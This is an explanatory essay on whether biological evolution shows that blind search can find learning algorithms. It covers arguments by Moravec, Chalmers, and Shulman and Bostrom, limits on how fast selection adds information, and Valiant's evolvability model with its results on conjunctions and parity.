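# Biological evolution as evidence that blind search can find learning algorithms

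## The argument and its premises

Biological evolution produced animals that learn from experience, and eventually human beings, without foresight. Since at least the 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have drawn on this history to make the evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence. They argue that if an undirected process could produce brains, then undirected search on a computer could find powerful learning algorithms, or at least that such algorithms cannot be extremely hard to find.

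### Selection, learning and two levels of search

Natural selection requires only a few conditions. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated them in 1970 as three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ in their bodies and behaviour. Those differences give them different rates of survival and reproduction in a given environment. Fitness, meaning success at surviving and reproducing, is heritable, so the offspring of successful parents tend to do well too. One of Darwin's examples was a wolf with unusually long legs. It runs faster, catches more prey and leaves more pups, many of which inherit the long legs, so long legs become common over many generations.

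New variants come from mutations, which are chance changes to the genome (an organism's full set of hereditary material). Wolves that need speed are no more likely to get a mutation for long legs than wolves that don't. Evolution is a blind search in the sense that it generates variants without regard to which will succeed, although selection then keeps the better ones. Biologists often picture this search as movement over a fitness landscape, in which each possible genome has a height equal to its reproductive success and genomes that differ by one mutation lie next to each other. Small improvements can carry a population a long way where the ground rises steadily, but selection cannot guide it across a flat plain to an isolated peak.

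A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses experience to change later behaviour. In one of the simplest, an animal at a fork in a path turns left with probability *p*. Each time it turns left and finds food, *p* rises by a fifth of the distance remaining to 1, to *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). Each time it turns left and finds nothing, *p* falls by a fifth. If the food is always on the left and *p* starts at 0.5, *p* rises to 0.6 after the first success and 0.68 after the second. After ten successes, the animal turns left about 95 percent of the time.

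Two searches shape such an animal's behavior. The inner search is learning, which happens within one lifetime and finds where the food is. The outer search is selection on genomes over generations, which can set the learning rule itself, including the value 0.2. An animal with that number at 0 never learns anything. An animal with it at 1 changes its habits completely after a single trial, which is a bad policy if the left fork is sometimes empty by chance. In either case, the genome does not contain the fact that the food is on the left.

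Alan Turing (1950) proposed building thinking machines by this same division of labour. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, instead of writing one for an adult mind. Some simple child machines could run on a rule much like the one above, in which a reward makes the events leading up to it more likely to recur and a punishment makes them less likely. Nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so the experimenter would test how well one learned, change it and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped that this process would be faster than evolution, partly because the survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and partly because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably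 think of a mutation to fix it. Turing's search was therefore not blind, since the experimenter could use foresight in choosing mutations.

Modern versions of the idea mostly aren't blind either. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, ran an outer search over learning rules for agents, programs that learn by trial and error, largely in video games. An initially random neural network determined how every agent in a large population updated itself. The resulting rule could train new agents in environments not used to discover it, and it matched or beat leading existing rules on several benchmarks. But at each step the system calculated a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the rule to improve performance. The result is therefore good evidence that an outer search can find a strong learning algorithm, but much weaker evidence that a search without gradients can.

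### What an existence proof establishes

The main evidence that blind search can find learning algorithms is life on Earth. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed building algorithms that generate general AI automatically. He argued that this is the only approach anyone can be certain will work, because it already has worked in Darwinian evolution, which he calls an "existence proof".

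Brains are an existence proof that a blind process can produce general intelligence. They don't show how likely that outcome was, how much computation it took, or whether anyone should try to produce intelligence the same way. Clune calls the computation that natural evolution needed "unfathomable", and he considers it an open scientific question how to abstract what made evolution succeed into a computationally feasible method.

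An existence proof covers only the kind of thing that exists. In *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2017), Dileep George accepts the human brain as proof that people will one day build general AI, but denies that it proves the same process could yield an arbitrarily powerful intelligence. The brain's generality has limits. George compares an intelligence without limits to a perpetual motion machine, which is easy to imagine but infeasible. Such an intelligence would need infinite computing power or infinite data.

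### From flight to a formal argument

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978, first dated July 1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec based a forecast on the existence proof. Birds, bats and insects flew before people did, so heavier-than-air flight was known to be possible. He thought the existence of several kinds of intelligent animal should give engineers the same confidence about intelligence.

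Moravec argued that if something has evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is not only possible but also cannot be impossibly difficult, because evolution and engineers face the same combinatorial problem. The number of possible assemblies grows exponentially with the number of parts, but building in stages reduces how many must be examined. Thirty parts that each come in two kinds allow about a billion combinations, but a designer who can settle them in three separate batches of ten has only about 3,000 to examine. Evolution also built in stages, from amino acids to proteins to cells to organs. The analogy is fair, but it assumes that engineers can find workable stages of their own and have the resources for a search on something like evolution's scale.

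Flight is also a poor precedent for predicting when human-level machines will arrive. People have always been able to see birds, so the existence of birds cannot explain why aeroplanes arrived when they did. Moravec attributed the timing to engine power and applied the same reasoning to computers: "With enough power anything will fly." He estimated that the machines of his day fell short by a factor of about a million and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years. Human-level machines did not arrive in the 1980s. His timetable depended on his estimate of computing power, and birds and octopuses provide no evidence about that.

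The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more neatly in 2010, and Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2012) reproduce his version in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* before critically examining it. The first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long. The conclusion is that they probably can. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, which Chalmers defends on the grounds that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should manage the job much faster.

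In *The Singularity*, a later reply to his critics, Chalmers read "before long" generously, as roughly within centuries. One critic, Arkady Plotnitsky, had suggested that evolution might require more complexity than anyone could reproduce in that time. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution only has to resemble the history of life in the respects that matter for producing an intelligent system, and that it could take a quite different route. He said he would be surprised if the needed complexity were out of reach for centuries, though he admitted he had no conclusive argument. He gave the evolutionary argument a "secondary role", behind the argument that people will be able to simulate a human brain in detail.

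### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that earlier writers had tended to blur. By human-level AI they mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Their argument from problem difficulty uses evolution only as a gauge of how hard the problem is, and it leaves engineers free to use any method they like. Slightly reworded, it runs:

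- **1′.** Evolution produced human intelligence.
- **2′.** If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
- **3′.** If it is non-hard for evolution, then engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult to build.
- **4′.** If they will not find it extremely difficult, they will probably build it before too long.
- **5′.** So engineers will build it before long.

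The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps 1′ and 2′ and then goes another way. It relies on genetic algorithms, which are programs that copy, mutate and select candidate solutions over many generations:

- **3″.** Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much cumulative optimization as natural selection performed in our evolutionary past.
- **4″.** So, before long, people who run genetic algorithms will get results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence included.

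Only the second version is about what blind search can do on a computer. In the first, blind search is evidence of how difficult the problem is, and people solve it by other means.

Both versions of the argument use the term "non-hard", which Shulman and Bostrom explain through two scenarios. In the non-hard scenario, many simple algorithms for intelligence are easy to find, and a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains. Human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the hard scenario, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck. Human-level intelligence then develops on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

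The true figure could lie anywhere in the vast range between these extremes. Suppose it were one planet in a million. A computer that faithfully reran the evolution of life would then need about a million runs for each success, which adds six orders of magnitude (six factors of ten) to the computing required. Premises 2′ and 3″ are therefore not independent, because the less often evolution succeeds, the more computing must be available for 3″ to hold.

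Each scenario also ties a claim about algorithms to a claim about planets, but one could be true without the other. Shulman and Bostrom themselves point out that improvements to intelligence often require more energy and slow an animal's growth to maturity. There might be many smooth paths to human-level intelligence that selection in the wild seldom favors. Human-level intelligence would then evolve on few planets, but an engineer who selected for it on purpose could still produce it fairly easily.

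### Where the objections land

Shulman and Bostrom treat 1′ as well established and are willing to grant 4′. The serious objections fall on the premises in between.

Observation selection effects threaten premise 2′, and therefore both versions of the argument. These biases arise because observers can find themselves only in places that produced observers. Whether intelligence is hard or non-hard, every civilization that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. Lucky background conditions threaten the same premise. Earth's geology, the layout of the Solar System or some accident in the first neurons might have been unusually favourable, and observers would have no direct way to notice. How much this weakens the premise depends on disputed principles for reasoning about one's own existence.

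The objection from computation applies to 3″, not 2′. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that even another century of steady growth in computing power would not be enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution, though cleverer search might greatly reduce the computation needed. The objection from the environment also applies mostly to 3″. Organisms evolved in a physically realistic world that already existed, while a programmer has to simulate one or find an adequate substitute. George adds that proteins and cells already obeyed the physics of the world in which organisms had to survive, so evolution's building blocks incorporated assumptions about that world. He thinks that evolving intelligence without such assumptions would be significantly harder than what biology did, and perhaps infeasible. If he is right, using as much computation as evolution did would not be enough to match its results.

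Premise 3′ is about engineers, and it risks making the argument circular. Shulman and Bostrom stress that optimism about engineers must be based on something other than evolution. But with enough optimism about engineers, the evolutionary argument becomes superfluous, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. For the same reason, success by engineers would not show that 2′ was true.

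Other objections apply directly to 3′. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* raises the possibility that evolution's enormous computation stored something in human genes that significantly guides human reasoning and is comparable to Ω, a number whose digits no short program can work out. If so, engineers could copy it from genes or brains but could not derive it from a simple definition of intelligence. The worry is coherent, though nobody has identified any such ingredient.

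*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* goes further and claims to have proved that creating human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the computation required grows impractically fast as the problem gets larger. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) replies that the proof lets the pairing of situations with behaviours follow any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, while the claim is about human behaviour in particular. This gap is serious because a task can be intractable in its worst case but manageable in the case that matters. The reply does not claim that human-level AI is inevitable, and the exchange neither proves nor refutes 3′.

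### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People draw two conclusions from evolutionary history. The weak one is that blind search can find some learning algorithm, perhaps one no more sophisticated than the rule for the fork in the path. The strong one is that blind search can find human-level intelligence with a feasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom's premises concern the strong conclusion. The weak one could hold even if the hard scenario is true, since a planet might have many animals that learn and never produce a civilization.

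The evidence therefore has to be weighed separately for each conclusion. Learning is found in many animals, including some, such as octopuses, that are only distantly related to humans, whereas the only known example of human-level intelligence is our own species, which is also the one assessing the evidence. The computation needed to simulate every nervous system that ever lived may defeat 3″, but evolving a learning rule with one adjustable number takes far less, and a laptop could do it in seconds.

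## How natural selection searches, and why it beats random sampling

### In what sense evolution is blind

Evolution is blind only in the sense that a mutation is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Some mutations can still be far more common than others, and the overall mutation rate can rise and fall.

The classic test used bacteria. When a virus kills nearly all the cells in a culture, a few often survive and pass their resistance on to their descendants. The virus might have caused the resistance, or the survivors might already have carried a mutation that made them resistant. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, explain how Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück told these possibilities apart in 1943. They grew small separate cultures of *Escherichia coli*, added the virus only at the end, and counted the resistant cells. If the virus causes resistance, every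 cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, so the counts should be similar across cultures. If the mutations come first, the counts depend on when each mutation happened. A mutant that appears with ten doublings still to go leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, and one that appears with two to go leaves four. Most cultures should then have few or no resistant cells, and an occasional culture should have a very large number.

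The most common count was zero, but one or a few cultures were jackpots, with hundreds of resistant cells. The variance between separate cultures ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. As a control, Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single large culture, whose cells all shared one history. They did this three times, and the variances were only 3.8, 15 and 27, so sampling error could not explain the jackpots.

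Luria and Delbrück rightly claimed this result only for the strain and virus they had used. Their strain lacked a working CRISPR-Cas system, a defence that about half of bacteria have. A bacterium with such a system can copy a fragment of an invading virus into its own genome, and its descendants inherit the protection. That variation is not blind, because the virus determines what the genome acquires. But the exception is narrow, since CRISPR works against invading genetic material and no comparable mechanism is known to give animals useful changes to their brains.

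John Cairns proposed that starving *E. coli* produce "directed" mutations, meaning the ones they need. According to *What is mutation?*, a 2019 review, biologists now attribute the mutations he studied to stress responses that raise the cell's mutation rate in general. The review describes similar mechanisms in organisms from bacteria to humans and suggests that regulated mutation may be the rule. Sceptics have replied that the extra mutations might be only an unavoidable by-product of repairing damaged DNA.

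Either way, evolution is still blind in the relevant sense. A starving cell that mutates faster tries more mutations, but it has no information about which ones would help. Biased rates could still make the search more efficient. If cells mutate more when they are badly adapted, or less in places where a change would probably be fatal, then a computer simulation with one fixed mutation rate would need more trials than nature did.

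Evolution's blind search is wasteful. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and that it doesn't use statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. A programmer could avoid both kinds of waste fairly easily.

### Too few creatures to try every genome

A blind search does not have to sample randomly from all possible genomes. Random sampling would draw each genome without using earlier successes, and life on Earth has not had nearly enough trials for that to work.

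The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated in 2004 that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth, as Shulman and Bostrom report. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^*n* possible sequences of *n* letters. If each creature had carried a different sequence, 10^40 creatures could have covered every sequence of up to 66 letters, and 10^30 creatures every sequence of up to 49. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) reports that no known organism with a DNA genome has fewer than 150,000 letters. A genome of that length has about 10^90,000 possible sequences.

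The huge uncertainty in Baum's estimate therefore makes almost no difference. Shulman and Bostrom note that he left out other planets, where evolution may also have occurred, but multiplying his count by another 10^20 would add only 33 letters.

This rules out exhaustive search, but it doesn't by itself rule out random sampling, which can stop at its first success. If one random genome in a billion made a working animal, 10^30 draws would be more than enough. Sampling fails only if working genomes are rarer than about one in 10^40. Nobody knows the true fraction, but it is presumably far smaller than that, because an animal has so many coordinated parts.

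### Keeping partial successes

Critics of evolution have often used numbers like these to argue that there has not been enough time for it. Suppose a primitive organism has to improve *L* genes, and each try at a gene has a 1/*K* chance of producing a better version. The chance that all *L* genes improve in the same try is 1/*K*^*L*, so this takes *K*^*L* tries on average.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, reply that this calculation wrongly assumes every partial success is lost. An improved gene for the eye does not vanish when an improved gene for the liver spreads. They compare evolution to guessing a word of *L* letters from an alphabet of *K* letters. In each round, the player guesses every letter that is still wrong, learns which guesses were correct, and keeps those letters.

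After *r* rounds, the expected number of wrong letters is *L*(1 − 1/*K*)^*r*. With *K* = 40 and *L* = 20,000, about 500 letters are right after the first round and about half after 27 rounds. After 300 rounds only about ten are still wrong. The expected number falls to one when

*r* = ln *L* / ln(*K*/(*K* − 1)) ≈ 390.

Wilf and Ewens estimate that about 390 rounds are needed. Their fuller formula, which accounts for the wait for the last few letters, gives about 414. Drawing the whole word afresh each time would take 40^20,000 draws, or about 10^32,041. (The paper gives 10^34,040, an arithmetic error.) Doubling the word's length adds only about 27 rounds but squares the number of draws.

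Wilf and Ewens chose these numbers to resemble biology. They assume 20,000 genes and a population with a million births a year. Each newborn has about five new mutations in its genes or the regions that regulate them, so each gene gets 250 new mutations a year across the population. If one in 10,000 of those is an improvement, each gene has about a 1 in 40 chance of getting an improvement in a given year.

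One round of guessing therefore corresponds to one year. Taken literally, the model implies that a species could replace all of its genes with better ones in about four centuries, an absurdly short time. A new mutation starts in a single individual, often disappears by chance even when it is useful, and takes many generations to spread if it survives. Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that only some favoured mutations take hold. Their model is a good rebuttal of the claim that evolution needs *K*^*L* tries, but it doesn't give realistic timescales.

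### What the guessing model leaves out

In the guessing game, a correct letter is correct whatever the other letters are, but the effect of a mutation at one genetic site often depends on what is at other sites. Geneticists call this interaction epistasis, and Peck and Waxman describe it as ubiquitous in living organisms.

They show how much this can matter with the NK model, a family of artificial fitness landscapes that Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. (Its K is unrelated to the one above.) A population starts with one random genome and accepts beneficial mutations until no single change would improve it. If the sites don't interact, the population always reaches the best possible genome. It has to change about 75 percent of its sites on the way, since a random letter out of four is wrong three times in four. If every site interacts with every other, the population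 is expected to get stuck after about ln(3*L* − 1) beneficial mutations. For a bacterium with 5 million sites, that is about 17 mutations, or one site in roughly 300,000, and the rest of the genome is still random.

Real organisms are between these extremes. Selection could not have produced eyes if every mutation unpredictably changed the effects of all the others, and eyes would have evolved far more easily if mutations did not interact at all.

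The guessing game also rewards each correct letter immediately, while some improvements are useless until several parts are in place. Suppose instead that a letter counts only when its whole block is correct, and that the player has to guess every letter of an unfinished block again in each round. With *K* = 40 and *L* = 20,000 as before, the number of rounds rises from about 390 to about 15,000 with blocks of two letters, about 850 million with blocks of five, and about 8 × 10^16 with blocks of ten. This is still far fewer than 10^32,041 draws, because the player keeps each completed block, but the player has to find each block by random sampling.

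*Evolution of Complexity. Molecular Aspects of Preassembly* reports a calculation by Durrett and Schmidt for fruit flies, in which one mutation disables a genetic switch and a second, specific mutation has to restore the trait. The expected wait is 9 million years, or 400,000 years if the second mutation is mildly advantageous. These waits are for one pair of mutations specified in advance. Evolution is not limited to one pair, and if a thousand different pairs would be useful, the first of them should appear much sooner. Still, a feature that needs many simultaneous changes and gives no benefit until the last one is effectively out of reach. Even when fitness rises along the way, the search is not always fast enough. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) shows that on many landscapes the time needed grows exponentially with the length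 of the sequence.

### How fast selection can add information

The player in the guessing game learns after every round exactly which of thousands of letters are right. Selection provides much less feedback, because the number of offspring an organism leaves is a single result that reflects all its genes at once. Several biologists and physicists have therefore tried to calculate how much information selection can put into a genome in one generation. They measure it in bits. One bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities.

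The simplest limit on selection comes from counting offspring. If two parents have 16 young and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the 16 can go on to reproduce. Selection has picked one in eight, which is three bits. This calculation comes from *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. In general, a pair with *N* offspring gives at most log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, so four offspring give at most one bit. Worden (2022) defends this limit in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*.

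J. B. S. Haldane's "The Cost of Natural Selection" (1957) rests on the same constraint. For a better version of a gene to replace an old one, carriers of the old version must leave fewer descendants, and a species can lose only a limited amount of reproduction this way. Motoo Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) converts this loss into a rate of information gain. The rate is proportional to the fitness that a population loses during the replacements. With Kimura's standard value for that loss, the rate is about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that animals had accumulated on the order of 10^8 bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began.

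The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex greatly changes how natural selection searches. In his model, which Worden describes to criticize it, a genome is a row of *G* sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation, the population doubles and then the less fit half dies.

Without sex, children differ from their parent only by mutation. Once a genome is better than random, a mutation is more likely to spoil a good site than to repair a bad one, so the average child is less fit than its parent. This loss grows in proportion to the number of mutations, while the spread in fitness among the children, which selection acts on, grows only with the square root of that number. More mutation therefore soon does more harm than selection can undo, and the population can gain at most roughly one bit of information per generation.

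With sex, each child gets a mixture of two parents' sites. The average child has as many good sites as the average parent, but individual children vary widely. In a random genome of *G* sites, the number of good sites varies like the number of heads in *G* coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2, and mixing keeps the spread at about that size. Removing the worse half of a bell curve raises its average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the population gains about 0.4√*G* good sites in a generation, at least at first. For a genome of 10^8 sites, that is about 4,000 bits.

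Worden thinks this result is irrelevant to any living species because fitness does not add up in this way. The enzymes in a chain of chemical reactions all have to work, so their contributions multiply, and if one is zero the product is zero. But multiplication alone barely weakens MacKay's argument. Selection in his model depends only on which individuals rank highest, and the ranking is the same whether small effects add or multiply, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The objection is much stronger for parts that are useless without each other, because the ranking then depends on combinations of parts. Worden also concedes that his own proof is not rigorous.

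Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, largely explain why the earlier limits disagree. They define information by comparing what evolution produces with selection and what it would produce without. If selection fixes the letters at *n* sites and leaves the rest to chance, it has stored 2*n* bits. They then prove a general bound:

information gained per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × *C*.

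Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 without sex and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* is the cost of selection, which measures, in bits, how unequally the members of the population reproduce. If only the better half of a population reproduces, and each member of that half has the same number of offspring, *C* is one bit.

Kimura's and Worden's limits amount to *C* alone, so the new bound is higher by a factor of about the population size. Populations can approach the new bound only when selection on each gene is weak. A new mutation in a population of *N* has a 1/*N* chance of taking over by luck, and a slight advantage can raise that chance at little cost. Under strong selection, most of the cost goes into making the mutation spread faster, which does not change the final result. In the extreme case, only carriers reproduce, the mutation takes over in a single generation,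 and selection gains only one bit per unit of cost, which is the old limit.

One simulation by Hledík and colleagues followed a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 genes of tiny effect. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits of information at each gene, but 88 bits in the trait that the genes jointly controlled, and this took 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. The result also weakens Worden's objection that MacKay counted information in genes when only visible traits matter.

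When evolution runs on a computer, a larger population reduces the number of generations needed, but the program has to test all *N* candidates in each generation. Dividing the bound by *N* gives at most *kC* bits per candidate tested. If the better half reproduces, this limit is one bit per test without sex and two with it, regardless of population size.

### From rates to totals

Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. If generations in our lineage have averaged about a year since then, there have been perhaps roughly 500 million of them. Small early animals probably bred faster than that, while apes breed far more slowly but account for only a small part of the period.

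| Limit | Bits per generation | Over 500 million generations |
|---|---|---|
| Kimura's standard rate | 0.29 | about 1.4 × 10^8 bits |
| MacKay, without sex | about 1 | about 5 × 10^8 bits |
| Hledík and colleagues, *N* = 10,000 and *C* = 0.03 | 600 | enough to fill the human genome in 10 million generations |
| MacKay, with sex and *G* = 10^8 | about 4,000 at first | enough to fill the model genome in the order of 10,000 generations |

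The human genome can hold at most about 6 × 10^9 bits, so time is not the constraint under either of the faster limits. Hledík and colleagues calculate that selection could in principle have filled a tenth of the genome in a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions probably undid earlier gains.

Even the slower limits allow selection to accumulate a lot of information. Peck and Waxman note that selection now preserves at least 7 percent of the human genome, which on a naive count is 49 megabytes, or about 4 × 10^8 bits. This is close to the total at one bit per generation, but the match means little, because in their example with maximal interaction, selection preserves every site of a genome that it has barely shaped.

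These totals are far too small to list a human brain's connections one by one, but vastly larger than a simple learning rule needs. If the genome of the animal at the fork in the path already encoded the rule, it would need about seven bits to set the rule's step size to within one percent.

Worden applies his limit to the human brain. He expects the brain to have gained less than one bit per generation, since selection also had to work on other traits, such as the immune system. With generations of 20 years, the brain would have gained less than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, in the past 2 million years. He concludes that the human brain has very little new design information compared with what earlier mammals already had. If he is right, the last step to human intelligence was a small modification of an existing design. But his figure depends on the old limit, and the rate in Hledík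 and colleagues' example would allow up to 60 million bits in the same period.

These figures are all upper limits on speed, and a small amount of information can still be very hard to find. Worden imagines a new sense organ, such as a fish's electric-field detector, that takes 40 bits to specify. At one bit per generation, selection could assemble it in 40 generations if every bit were useful as soon as it appeared. If only the complete organ were useful, a blind search would have to find one combination out of about a trillion.

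## What selection provably can and cannot find

Limits on information cap how fast selection can work, but they leave open which abilities it can reach in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant formalized this question by treating evolution as a restricted kind of learning and asking which behaviours it can reliably acquire with a realistic population size and number of generations.

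### Valiant's model

Suppose a cell either makes a certain protein or doesn't, depending on its circumstances. These consist of *n* facts that are each true or false, such as whether the cell is already making each of *n* other proteins. Each combination of facts has a best response. The target function is the rule that always gives the best response, and the candidate is the rule that the genome currently encodes. A candidate's score is the share of circumstances in which it responds correctly minus the share in which it responds wrongly, with circumstances weighted by how often they occur. A perfect candidate scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

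Each generation has four steps:

1. Mutation produces a limited pool of variants of the candidate.
2. Each variant goes through a limited number of experiences, which give it an overall score.
3. If any variants beat the candidate by more than a small tolerance, one of them replaces it.
4. If none do, a variant with about the same score replaces it. This can be an unchanged copy.

Valiant calls a class of targets evolvable if this process, from any starting candidate, comes as close as required to every target in the class with high probability. The pool size, the number of experiences and the number of generations must all stay below some polynomial in *n* and 1/ε, where *n* is the number of facts and ε is the permitted shortfall from a perfect score. With 50 facts, a pool of *n*² variants has 2,500 members, while a pool of 2^*n* would have more than 10^15.

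The important restriction, in step 2, is that selection responds only to the total score, whereas a student can look at the particular questions they got wrong. Valiant justifies this by suggesting that the relationship between genome and behaviour may be so complicated that the details of a failure cannot guide mutation.

### Why conjunctions can evolve

A monotone conjunction is a rule of the form "respond only if every fact on this list is true". Suppose that the target list is A, B and C, and that each fact is true half the time, independently of the others, which is what Valiant means by a uniform distribution. The cell starts with an empty list and therefore always responds. It might then evolve like this:

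| Candidate's list | Score |
|---|---|
| empty | −0.75 |
| D | 0 |
| A, D | 0.5 |
| A, B, D | 0.75 |
| A, B, C, D | 0.875 |
| A, B, C | 1 |

D is irrelevant to the target, but adding it helps at first because the cell was responding far too often. Once the list contains A, B and C, removing D helps. Every step changes one item and raises the score.

Valiant proves that something like this always happens with monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution. His mutations add, remove or swap an item, so there are only about *n*² to try. The number of generations needed grows roughly as *n* log(*n*/ε). Long lists aren't a problem, because a rule with a long list almost never responds, so a much shorter list approximates it well.

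A polynomial number can still be large. Valiant's proof allows on the order of (*n*/ε)^6 experiences for testing a variant, which is about 10^18 with 50 facts and an ε of 0.05. The proof shows that this many are enough, but far fewer might be sufficient.

### Why parity cannot

A parity function outputs yes when an odd number of the facts on its list are true. If the list is A, B and C, it outputs yes when exactly one or all three are true.

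Suppose a candidate has found two of the three facts, A and B, and computes their parity. It is right whenever C is false and wrong whenever C is true, so it scores 0. A candidate that looks only at A also scores 0. All seven incorrect lists that can be made from these three facts, including the empty one, score exactly 0, while the correct list scores 1, so finding part of the answer does not raise the score.

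With three facts, selection could try all eight possible lists. Even with 50 facts, there are only 19,600 lists of three. The search becomes difficult when the list can have any length, because 50 facts then allow 2^50 possibilities.

Other kinds of candidate do get some signal. The rule "respond if A, B and C are all true" is right in five of the eight cases, so it scores 0.25 against their parity. But under the uniform distribution, the squares of any candidate's scores against all possible parity targets add up to 1, so a candidate can't score 0.01 or more, in either direction, against more than 10,000 of them. A million candidates could together detect at most 10^10 of the 10^15 parity targets on 50 facts, or about one in 100,000. Michael Kearns had used the difficulty of getting information about parity from such averages to prove a limit on learning. Valiant applies Kearns's theorem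 to evolution, showing that no choice of genome or mutations makes parity evolvable under the uniform distribution.

A learner that can see individual experiences can learn parity easily. For example, if only A is true and the right response is yes, then A is on the list. Each experience gives one equation about what the list contains, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains how Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves them in polynomial time.

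Valiant's theorem rules out reliably evolving a genome that contains an arbitrary parity rule, but it leaves open whether selection could produce an animal that works out parity rules from its own experience. The outer search would then have to find a method for solving equations rather than a particular parity rule, and nobody has proved whether such a method is evolvable.

### How powerful the model is

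In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable in this model if and only if an efficient algorithm can learn it from correlational statistical queries. Such an algorithm can only propose a rule and receive an estimate of how well that rule agrees with the target, without ever seeing an example. Feldman's *Robustness of Evolvability* restates and extends this result.

Such an algorithm can imitate evolution, as one would expect, but evolution can also imitate any such algorithm, which is surprising. Roughly, whether a mutation survives can answer one of the algorithm's questions, and the genome stores the answer for later use. This works because Valiant allows mutation to be any randomized procedure that a computer could run efficiently. The negative results are therefore very strong, since they hold even for extremely sophisticated mutation. The positive results are weaker evidence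 about biology, because copying errors may not be able to carry out the required procedure.

What selection can find also depends on how common different circumstances are. Feldman (2011), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, proved that conjunctions are not evolvable if the same process has to work for every distribution of circumstances. But that result assumes that responses are yes or no. Feldman points out that a cell can make an intermediate amount of a protein and suffer an intermediate penalty. If the penalty is the square of the error, conjunctions become evolvable under every distribution.

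If the right response is *f* = ±1 and the cell's response is *r*, the squared error is 1 − 2*fr* + *r*². The middle term measures agreement with the target, as before. The extra information comes from the last term, which does not involve the target and so indicates which circumstances are common. Even with this information, selection cannot find parity.

Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, found that evolution can also be limited by how much computation mutation can do. He constructed targets in which part of the correct behaviour encodes, bit by bit, a set of examples of the rest. Selection can easily recover the code, but mutation must then produce a rule that fits the examples, which is computationally intractable under a standard assumption about how hard circuits are to learn. Polynomial population sizes and numbers of generations would be enough only if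 mutation could do an unrealistic amount of computing.

Kanade also added sexual recombination to Valiant's model, in *Evolution with Recombination* (2011). Recombination exponentially reduces the number of generations needed to evolve conjunctions and some other targets under restricted distributions, because different lineages can make improvements in parallel and then combine them. This requires a larger population. Selection still depends only on overall scores, so recombination does not make parity evolvable.

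### The model on a computer

Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, tested the model with a genetic algorithm. They used 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 variables, scored variants on 1,000 random inputs per generation and counted a run as successful if its candidate scored above 0.95. Their general conjunctions can include "not", and disjunctions respond if at least one item on the list is true. Under the uniform distribution, they found:

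| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Monotone conjunctions and disjunctions | success in 1.0 to 1.2 generations at every size |
| General conjunctions | 80 percent success at 10 variables, after 34 generations on average |
| General disjunctions | 40 percent success at 10 variables, after 58 generations on average |
| Majority (at least half the inputs are true) | success falls to 60 percent at 50 variables |
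| Parity | success only at 5 variables |

General conjunctions and disjunctions did well at most other sizes. Fidalgo and Ye attribute the dip at 10 variables to large plateaus in the landscape, but their pass mark may explain it better. A conjunction of ten facts is true in about one case in a thousand, so a candidate that never responds scores 0.998 without having found anything. If a typical target used half the variables, it would have at least ten facts at 20 variables or more, and almost any candidate that rarely responds would pass. At 10 variables, it would have five facts, and never responding would score 0.9375, just short of passing. The very fast success of monotone conjunctions is suspicious for the same reason.

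The parity result agrees with the theorem but adds little to it. Ten variables allow only 1,024 lists, and a search that tried three new ones in each of 500 generations would have covered them all. Failure at that size must have more to do with how this program searched than with an exponential barrier.

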